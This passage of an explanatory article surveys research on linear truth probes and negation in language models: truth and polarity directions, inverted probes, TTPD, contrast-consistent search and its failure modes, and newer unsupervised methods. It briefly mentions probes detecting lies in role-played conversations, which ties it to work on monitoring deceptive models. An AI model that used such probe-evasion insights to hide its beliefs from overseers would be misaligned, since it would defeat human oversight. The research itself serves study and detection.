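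A better test is to train a single linear probe on both affirmative and negated sentences and score it separately on each. Suppose a model's activations recorded only how closely the words were associated and whether the sentence contained "not". A linear probe would need a positive weight on association to rank the affirmative sentences correctly and a negative weight to rank the negated ones, so no single probe could do both. If one succeeds, the model has probably combined the two pieces of information itself. A probe with hidden layers, like Azaria and Mitchell's, could combine them on its own, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model had done so.

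A linear probe passed this test in October 2026. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how language models treat different users, fitted one truth direction to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The direction had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and 1.0 among negated ones. Applied unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model, it had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements.

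The original failure no longer occurs in this model when researchers fit the direction with negation in mind. But the direction was less reliable on single sentences than these scores might suggest. In the median model, it identified only half of the true statements when the cut-off let 1% of false ones pass as true, and 76% when the cut-off let 5% pass.

### Whether negation is special

Negation may only have been the first change researchers tried. If truth probes fail as badly under other changes, the failures are better evidence of how fragile probes are than of how models handle "not".

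Counting is harder for probes than negation. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities, using activations from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It worked well on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and", but much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar sentences about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists. One trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information.

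As they had with negation, Haller and colleagues trained new probes on statements altered in several other ways. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the words into the order used by the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. All of these changes made true and false statements harder to separate, whereas negation did not. Translation had this effect even though the translated text was no more surprising to the model. Larger models did not clearly do better. For the same type of probe, the separation deteriorated fastest in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the largest model they tested. This does not fit well with the idea that larger models have more robust representations of truth, although Bao and colleagues' results on negation support it.

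A probe's score for a statement also depends on the other text in the prompt. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how the score changed when they put a premise before the statement. The premise that four children are playing in some water should raise the score for "The children are wet", and on average such premises did move scores in the right direction. The researchers then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, neither of which should affect the score. In Llama 2 7B, with probes trained without premises, these replacements often moved the score about as far as the real premise had. With probes trained on premises, the replacements had roughly 40% to 80% of the real premise's effect. Differences in the surrounding text could therefore make the scores for a statement and its negation inconsistent.

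A probe may even give a confident verdict on a statement the model has no information about. For *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", along with negated ones. They tested 16 open models with between about 3 and 14 billion parameters. Probes with only two outputs, true and false, often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a statistical procedure that let the probes abstain. Probes trained with a third category, "neither", did considerably better.

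"Neither" may not be the right label for all of these sentences. On Russell's view of names and descriptions that refer to nothing, a claim that a nonexistent city is in a nonexistent country is false. A confident "true" for such a claim is harder to defend. The result also matters for consistency tests, because a probe could pass by giving opposite verdicts on a statement about Staakess and its negation even if the model has no opinion about either.

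A probe trained on negations can still confuse truth with other properties, such as following instructions. von Klinski and colleagues trained linear probes on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, following Marks and Tegmark and later work by Bürger. They then tested the probes on answers where correctness conflicted with following instructions. If a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" follows it but is wrong. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.070, almost a complete inversion, and a version adapted to chat scored 0.105. Both usually ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct ones that didn't, just as earlier probes had ranked false negations above true ones.

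The researchers fixed this by adding training examples in which the model was told to answer incorrectly. The new probe scored 1.000 on the same test, although they acknowledge that they designed its training to remove exactly this confusion. They report similar findings for Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google. All the models in these experiments have publicly available weights, which outside researchers need to record activations. The strongest commercial models do not have public weights, so these results do not cover them.

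## Why probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones

Probes trained only on affirmative sentences sometimes work on negated ones, sometimes perform at chance, and sometimes mislabel almost all of them. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes a simple geometric model of activations from which all three outcomes follow.

They used statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, along with negated versions of each. They ran these through an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12, where true and false statements separated most clearly. According to their model, each activation is roughly a sum of three parts:

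a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the set of statements the sentence belongs to, such as negated statements about cities. The label τ is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every sentence. Bürger and colleagues call t_G the general truth direction because it points from false to true for both affirmative and negated sentences. They call t_P the polarity-sensitive truth direction because it points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

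| Sentence | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

t_P is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Japan, so it tracks whether the sentence would be true without the "not". For simple sentences like these, that is nearly the same as the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suspected some probes of detecting.

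t_P separates true affirmative sentences from false ones, which a direction that only registered whether a sentence contains "not" couldn't do. The two are easy to confuse, and some later papers call t_P the polarity direction. In the equation, any constant difference between affirmative and negated sentences goes into μ, because each set has its own average. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, isolated this difference by subtracting the activations of affirmative sentences from those of their negations. In Gemma-3-12B, adding the resulting direction to the activations during translation put a negation into the translations of 99% of affirmative English sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 95% of negated ones. Random directions typically had no effect.

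### Fitting the two directions

Bürger and colleagues compute each μ as a plain average, then fit t_G and t_P by least squares, choosing the two vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the actual activations and those the equation predicts.

If the training data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of sentence, the solution is easy to write down. Let d_A be half the difference between the average activations of true and false affirmative sentences, and let d_N be the same for negated sentences. Then:

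t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 2

t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 2

t_P is zero if truth shifts the activation in the same way for affirmative and negated sentences, and t_G is zero if the two shifts are exactly opposite.

To test the directions, Bürger and colleagues fitted them without one topic, then used them to classify that topic's statements. t_G was accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. t_P was accurate on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to zero. They also averaged away variation unrelated to truth and found that two dimensions captured more than 60% of what was left. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a sizeable third dimension.

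Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" do not fit the division into affirmative and negated sentences. They separated only along t_G, as if p were zero. In the older LLaMA-2-13B, such comparisons separated in opposite directions, and "smaller" seems to have worked rather like a negation.

### When a probe generalises, guesses or inverts

Bürger and colleagues explain that a probe trained on affirmative sentences finds a mixture of t_G and t_P. The following calculation shows when such a mixture fails. It uses only their equation but is not in their paper.

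True affirmative sentences lie in the direction t_G + t_P from false ones, so take a probe whose weights are t_G + t_P. Its score for a sentence is the product of these weights with the activation, after subtracting μ. Assume that t_G and t_P are orthogonal (at right angles), so that their product is zero. The scores are then:

affirmative: (t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

negated: (t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

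Here |t_G| is the length of t_G. The result for negated sentences holds even if the directions are not orthogonal, because the cross terms cancel. What the probe does with negated sentences therefore depends on which direction is longer:

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Score of a true affirmative sentence | Score of a true negated sentence | Result on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Generalises |
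| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Guesses |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | Inverts |

Each probe gives false sentences the same scores as the corresponding true ones, but with the opposite sign. The probe that generalises and the one that inverts both give true affirmative sentences a score of 5, so no test on affirmative sentences could tell them apart.

Real probes don't have exactly these weights, because training also reduces their weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. But the same reasoning applies to any weights w. The score for a negated sentence is τ(w·t_G − w·t_P), so the probe inverts its labels on negated sentences when w·t_P is greater than w·t_G.

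Samuel Marks described a more general version of the problem in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024). The XOR of two features is a third feature that is present when exactly one of the two is. If one feature never varies in the training data, a probe can't distinguish the other feature from their XOR. Rohin Shah had claimed that models represent XORs even when the XORs have no obvious use. Marks ran experiments to refute this, but the results supported Shah.

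In practice, probes often generalise, even though this argument, taken literally, implies that their training data would have to vary every feature the model represents, which is infeasible. Shah's explanation was that models represent useful features more strongly than incidental combinations, which here means that the vectors for useful features are longer.

People usually describe t_P as the XOR of truth and negation, but truth is equally the XOR of t_P and negation. For example, the truth of "Paris is not in France" depends on whether Paris and France go together and on the "not". A model that reads from left to right and builds up meaning over many layers could well represent the association first and the truth of the whole sentence later, so t_P may be a step towards computing truth rather than a by-product of it.

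### How the balance changes between layers

Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results fit this explanation. They report the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains. If the directions are orthogonal, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the derivation, so we can use them to predict how a probe trained on affirmative sentences will behave.

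| Layer | Share for t_G | Share for t_P | Prediction for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Inversion |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Guessing |
| 16 | larger | smaller | Generalisation |

The first prediction matches the AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, and the last matches the recovery in the middle layers. The best evidence for layer 12 comes from Bürger and colleagues, who found that true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction. This match is slightly looser because they used Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1.

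The derivation predicts only whether true negated sentences score higher or lower than false ones on average. How close the AUROC gets to 0 or 1 also depends on how widely individual activations scatter. At layer 7, the two shares add up to only 0.48, so about half of the truth-related variance lies outside both directions.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, provides an independent check on a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The cosine of the angle between d_A and d_N was −0.415, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. A negative cosine implies that t_P is longer than t_G. If the two are orthogonal, the squared length of t_P is about 2.4 times that of t_G. The derivation therefore predicts inversion, and the affirmative direction indeed had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones.

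Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture reflects "a stage of transition" in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. In their account, early layers mostly capture surface features, and truth becomes separate from polarity only in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had looked at one layer per model, including layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Their equation can still hold at every layer, with different lengths for t_G and t_P, but a researcher who probes a few layers earlier or later may reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

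The layer explanation may not explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of LLaMA 30B, and their probes still scored below chance on negated science facts. Vicidomini's inversion occurred at layer 14 of 28. Perhaps t_P stays longer than t_G through more layers in older or smaller models, which would also fit Bao and colleagues' finding that probes transferred better in more capable models. Measuring both lengths at every layer of LLaMA 30B would test this directly.

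Fixing the negation problem does not make probes reliable on every task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate in later layers than probes for facts about cities. Probes did much worse on equations with more operations, and one trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. On statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country, performance dropped when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model may only need to check whether both are in the country. Poulis and colleagues infer that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts, and become unreliable when judging a statement requires keeping track of intermediate results. Their largest model had about 9 billion parameters, so truth directions may be reliable for a different range of tasks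 in larger models.

### Inversion is not ignorance

A probe with an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences is far more informative than one at 0.5, because reversing its output gives nearly perfect results. Vicidomini's 0.079, for example, would become 0.921. Chance does not plausibly explain scores this low. Poulis and colleagues set aside 478 test sentences for each of these tasks, and with that many, guessing would give an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of cases.

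Laubrock makes the same distinction using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge gives one answer. A general leaning towards "true" doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't push the AUROC below 0.5. A better cut-off would therefore correct the leaning, but it wouldn't correct scores whose order is inverted.

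Inversion also explains why some probes regularly fail on pairs of sentences. In the example where t_P is twice as long as t_G, "Paris is in France" scores 5 and "Paris is not in France" scores 3. The probe marks both as true, as it did with the sentences about the earth's orbit. The score mostly reflects whether Paris and France are associated, which they are, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model takes both sentences to be true.

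To correct a probe that gets negated sentences backwards, someone has to know which sentences contain "not" and reverse only those verdicts. That person does the last step of the reasoning, so the corrected verdicts don't show that the model has already worked out the right answer at that layer. The activations may contain the association and the negation separately, before the model has combined them.

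Whether it has combined them depends on t_G, and t_G can be informative even when short. At the layer where Vicidomini's affirmative direction scored 0.079 on negated facts, t_G scored 0.954. So a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can fail almost completely on negated ones, even though the same activations contain a direction that handles negation.

Some inversion may come from the wording of the training statements rather than from the language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, without any activations, and tested it on the negated versions. The classifier scored 0.35, where guessing gives 0.5. If most of the training sentences that mention Peru happen to be true, the classifier learns to treat "Peru" as a sign of truth, but most of the negated versions of those sentences are false. Marks and Tegmark's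 probe for their 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on the same test, so t_P isn't needed to explain its mild inversion. The near-total inversions are harder to explain this way, especially Vicidomini's, because he tested on facts left out of the fitting.

### A probe built on t_G

If the cause of the failure is that t_G and t_P get mixed together, the obvious remedy is to fit them separately and use only t_G. Bürger and colleagues' method, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), does this in four steps:

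1. Fit t_G to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Fit a direction that points from negated to affirmative statements, using logistic regression, a standard method for training linear classifiers.
3. Measure how far each activation lies along both directions, and multiply the t_G value by the square root of the number of tokens in the statement.
4. Train a second logistic regression on the resulting two numbers.

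The direction in step 2 registers only polarity, so it is not t_P, despite the method's name. Because the final classifier is linear, this direction can shift the cut-off for negated statements but can't reverse which side of it counts as true. The method adjusts for length because the t_G signal gets weaker in longer statements. Bürger and colleagues estimated this adjustment from a single noisy dataset and say that it is probably quite inaccurate.

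On topics left out of training, TTPD was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.5% for plain logistic regression trained on the same mix of affirmative and negated statements. The gain on simple statements therefore came from including negated examples, not from TTPD's more elaborate method. TTPD did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75.1% against 70.2%) and on lies in role-played conversations.

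Later uses of the name may not refer to exactly the same procedure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a version that finds the truth direction by predicting labels from activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict activations from labels. These two regressions give different directions in general.

### Whether t_G is a single feature

Even a direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences might not correspond to a single feature in the model. A commenter raised this possibility under an online summary of *Truth is Universal*. The direction t_G may be a sum of several features, such as the XOR of "is true" and "is in French", or "is true and ends a sentence". A probe could then work on English sentences and fail on French ones, for the same reason that earlier probes failed on negated ones.

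Bürger replied that he and his co-authors couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change to the input. In favor of t_G, he pointed out that they had fitted it to short statements ending in a full stop, but it also worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, role-played conversations and sentences ending in an exclamation mark. He agreed that they would need many more such tests to be confident that t_G is an elementary feature, "if something like that even exists".

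Later evidence mostly suggests that t_G does not fully account for the separation between true and false statements. In Bürger and colleagues' data, true and false statements about cities remained separable after removing both t_G and t_P from the activations, so other features must correlate with truth on that topic. Vicidomini found that a single direction did almost as well as a full linear probe on well-known facts (0.938 against 0.989) but much worse on a mixture of two datasets (0.638 against 0.841). A single direction seems to be a compromise between somewhat different truth directions for different subjects.

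The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost orthogonal. A direction fitted to bare statements may therefore miss much of what the model computes when asked to judge a claim.

None of this shows whether the model uses t_G. A suitable test would change an activation along t_G alone and check whether the model's judgements of affirmative and negated sentences both change as expected. Nguyen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for negation, but not for truth.

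### Negation as a check on trained-in beliefs

*Social Priors* uses t_G differently, to test whether copies of Qwen3-32B had come to represent the claim in their own training documents as true. The researchers trained each copy on invented documents about why people use AI assistants. Depending on the copy, these documents said that most users want to help others, exploit others, pursue their own legitimate goals or simply get a task done.

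The truth direction in this study that perfectly separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, is a t_G. The researchers fitted it at layer 49 of the original model to statements about cities and Spanish words and their negations. Along it, each copy's activations lay further towards "true" for its own claim than for the other three.

That alone could mean t_G picks up familiarity, since each copy had read its own claim thousands of times. So the researchers negated all the claims. If t_G tracks truth, negation should lower the score of the claim a copy had learned and raise the scores of the three it should reject. They compared the change for a copy's own claim with the average change for the others, so that any general effect of adding "not" would cancel out. The expected pattern appeared in all 12 copies, three for each kind of document.

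This result is more convincing because the researchers had instructed the model that wrote the documents to state each finding affirmatively and to avoid phrasings such as "X, not Y". The copies would therefore have had little chance to learn from the documents how to treat the negated claims. A direction that tracked only familiar combinations of words should have given a claim and its negation similar scores.

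## Using negation consistency to search for beliefs

*Social Priors* used negation to check a truth direction that researchers had already fitted to labelled sentences. Researchers can also use negation to look for such a direction without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method for doing this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to avoid labels because people can label only the sentences they can judge, and a model might one day encode facts its developers don't know. They argued that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". The main one is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

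### How contrast-consistent search works

To use CCS, researchers turn each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but CCS uses no labels showing which. The researchers run both inputs through the language model and record the activation at the last token of each.

These activations differ in a way that has nothing to do with truth, because one input ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. A linear probe then turns each result into a score between 0 and 1. Write p(x⁺) for the score of the "Yes" input and p(x⁻) for the score of the "No" input. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

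consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores sum to 1, but a probe could achieve that by giving every input 0.5. The confidence loss rules this out by requiring one of the scores to be close to 0. The confidence loss would not work alone either, since a probe could minimize it by giving every input 0.

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and picks "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. High scores could mean either "true" or "false", because a probe with all its scores reversed would satisfy the requirements just as well. Burns and colleagues suggest finding out which by taking two statements that the probe puts in opposite groups and joining them with "and". One of the two is false, so the combined statement must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the "false" group.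 In their experiments, they instead scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so the accuracy of a CCS probe is never below 50%.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. When they put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This may not show that CCS recovers what a model knows when its answers are wrong, because correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The model may simply have performed badly on an unusual prompt.

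### What the losses reward

Neither loss mentions truth. The table shows what a few pairs of scores would cost.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If a model's credence in a statement is 0.6, an accurate probe would assign 0.6 to the statement and 0.4 to its negation, for a loss of 0.16. Assigning 0.99 and 0.01 instead would reduce the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards these extremes whatever the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a CCS probe could at best show which of the two the model considers more likely, not how confident it is. Some scoring rules do reward accurate reports of credence, but using them requires knowing which statements are true, and CCS is designed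 to work without that information.

The losses don't even always favor consistency. Scores of 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to only 0.8, cost less than 0.5 and 0.5.

A worse problem arises when the contrast pairs consist of a sentence and its negation. A probe that detects only the word "not" could give 0.99 to every sentence without it and 0.01 to every sentence with it. Its loss would be 0.0001 on every pair, the same as for a probe that gives 0.99 to every truth and 0.01 to every falsehood. But the "not" probe classifies every affirmative sentence as true, so if half of those are true, it classifies only half the sentences correctly.

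Levinstein and Herrmann found almost exactly this when they tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, using their statements about science and companies and the negations of those statements. At layer 56, the total loss was only .003. The average score was .990 for affirmative sentences and .012 for negated ones, although about half of each group was true. Accuracy was .568, where .5 is the lowest possible result. Results at the last layer were similar. At layer 52, the probe achieved a low loss in some other way, and its accuracy was .502.

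Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented the probes from separating affirmative from negated sentences. Once the two groups have the same average, no linear probe can put all of one group above a cut-off and all of the other below it, because their averages would then also lie on opposite sides. But the probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use other differences between the groups, such as how widely the activations spread. Levinstein and Herrmann say that the other designs they tried gave similar results. Even so, the figures are stronger evidence against the two losses than against the linear probe that Burns and colleagues used.

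### Other features that pass

Better normalisation might hide the word "not" from the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this would not solve the underlying problem. Let x be a statement and P any property of it, such as being commonly believed. By the laws of probability:

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

If the probability that x is both true and commonly believed is 0.7, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.3. A probe that gave these probabilities to the statement and its negation would be consistent, but it would not be measuring truth. The same holds for any other property, so consistency can't single out truth.

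The equation makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because such a probe has to detect different properties in the two sentences. If it detected "true and commonly believed" in both, a little-known truth and its negation would each score close to 0, and the consistency loss would be close to 1. Consistency therefore excludes some properties, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept, but it does not exclude popular opinion.

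Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a more general result that applies to any rule assigning 1 or 0 to each question, however arbitrary. If the probe's score for "Yes" is the number the rule assigns, and its score for "No" is 1 minus that number, then one score is always 1 and the other 0, so both losses are zero.

For example, the rule could assign 1 to questions with an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the probe outputs "Yes" for both and has the lowest possible loss.

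A second theorem covers probes whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Reversing such a probe's scores (subtracting each from 1) on any set of questions leaves its loss unchanged. For example, if a probe gives "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3, reversing the scores gives 0.2 and 0.7. The first pair sums to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The theorem holds for the confidence loss only if that loss is corrected to treat scores near 1 like scores near 0. By choosing which questions to reverse, one can turn any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers at the same loss.

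The theorems show that these probes exist, but they don't show that training would find them. For instance, a linear probe probably can't count letters from an activation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

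In the second, more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of each review to her. The probes now mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes had not necessarily found a representation of her beliefs. Each input contained both Alice's verdict and a proposed answer, so a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two words matched.

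That explanation does not work for a third experiment, in which the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, but they were fairly accurate on other topics.

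Consistency may contribute little even when CCS works. A simpler method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It has no consistency loss, yet Burns and colleagues found that it was 70.1% accurate, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. Both seem to pick up whatever differs most within the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) says that normalisation removes the most prominent difference, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

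Farquhar and colleagues found things other than beliefs that pass the test, so consistency under negation is not sufficient for a representation to be a belief, or even to track truth. It could still be necessary, because they did not find a belief that fails the test. The failures of CCS also don't show that the models had no consistent view. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of their experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers when CCS found "Banana" and "Shed".

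### Testing a claim and its negation together

Standard CCS usually contrasts "Yes" with "No", so a probe can satisfy the losses even if none of its inputs contain the word "not". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses this to test negation separately. Its method, Polarity-Aware CCS, pairs a harmful claim, such as a racist generalisation, with a safe one, such as its denial, and adds "Yes" and "No" to each, giving four inputs. The losses require opposite scores for the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same claim, but they do not require the probe to treat the harmful and safe claims as opposites, so the test is whether it does.

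One of their measures is the Contradiction Index:

CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

Suppose the probe scores the "Yes" versions of the two claims 0.85 and 0.88, and the "No" versions 0.15 and 0.12. It then accepts both claims, and the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.766. If it instead scores the safe claim 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index falls to 0.198.

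The index also rises when a probe is consistent but unsure. Suppose it gives the safe claim 0.7 and the harmful one 0.3, and reverses these numbers for the "No" versions. Every pair of opposites then sums to 1, but the index is 0.42. In larger models, the median index was 0.41 in layers where the probe separated safe from harmful claims well. This could reflect some real contradictions or consistent, low-confidence scores.

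Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated safe from harmful claims with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher accuracy and a lower Contradiction Index.

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If a probe had responded only to the presence of an extra word, the index should have barely changed. In the larger models, it changed by an average of 0.322 across layers where the probe had worked at least moderately well. The probes weren't simply detecting "not" either. The word occurred in 52.8% of the harmful claims and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only "not" would have been about 53% accurate.

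This is better evidence of sensitivity to negation than a low CCS loss is, but it isn't necessarily evidence of belief. Every safe claim in these datasets is also more socially acceptable than its harmful counterpart. A probe that detected acceptability instead of truth would also reverse its classification when someone added "not" to a racist statement.

Some of the pairs are not strict negations. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". These statements are opposed, but both would be false if women were effective leaders in only a few fields. A model can therefore reject both without contradicting itself, but the Contradiction Index counts this as a contradiction. This may not have mattered much, since the index differed by only 0.073 on average between the dataset that included such pairs and the one with only strict negations.

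### Adding more constraints

If negation alone admits too many features, further logical requirements might exclude some of them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) try this in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*. Their method, LoVer, chooses among several solutions that a model has written to the same problem. They follow each solution with "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer." and train a small neural network, without labels, to score both versions from the model's activations. LoVer requires the two versions to have opposite scores. It also requires equal scores for solutions that reach the same final answer, and allows only one final answer per problem to be right.

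They then removed one requirement at a time. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when LoVer chose the answer with the highest-scoring single solution.

| Requirements used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 50.4% |
| Without equal scores for the same answer | 44.2% |
| Without only one right answer | 38.1% |
| Without negation consistency | 34.8% |

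Without the requirement that exactly one answer be right, the network tended to give every "true" version a score of 1 and every "false" version a score of 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes learned the same shortcut with "not". The requirement prevents this, because the scores of three different answers can't all be 1 if they must sum to 1. But it isn't purely logical, since it assumes that one of the model's answers is correct.

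LoVer's accuracy rose to 53.1% when it added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. Choosing the most common answer gave 43.8%, and the same network trained with labels reached 61.2%. Wang and colleagues' method is therefore useful for picking answers, but as a way of finding beliefs it has the same weakness as earlier methods, because "this is the answer most people would give" also satisfies all three requirements.

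*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies less on logic, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels instead of a direction in activation space. It gives higher scores to labels that the language model can predict from one another, and penalises contradictions such as marking two different answers to a mathematics problem both correct. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. ICM also did much better than CCS.

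This success came mostly from predictability. Removing the logical constraints made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. The constraints were essential on a task of choosing the better of two replies, because without them ICM almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that logical consistency mainly prevents this failure. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence can still improve accuracy. It treats the pre-trained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which sets of answers are plausible, so preferring coherent answers means preferring those that best fit what the model learned from its training text. If that is right, the method's accuracy depends on what the model has already learned, and a widespread error in the training text could be just as coherent as the truth.

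Wen and colleagues designed a test to make ICM fail, and the result shows how much the method depends on the model. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM was no more accurate than guessing, although labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that further consistency requirements would not be enough to isolate a model's own knowledge. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict what they write, and those people's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might have only a few features that are consistent in this way, in which case researchers could list them and identify which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because text on the internet reflects the views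 of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and a model could usefully represent all of them.

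## Model answers to questions with and without "not"

Probes and searches such as CCS need a model's activations, which outside researchers can't record for the strongest commercial models. These researchers can still ask the models questions with and without "not" and compare the answers.

Early language models often ignored the word "not". In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and it often completed both in the same way. In 2023, Truong and colleagues found that GPT-style models were similarly insensitive to negation. Current models do much better on simple true-or-false questions but still make errors on other kinds of question.

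### Asking what is not the capital of Spain

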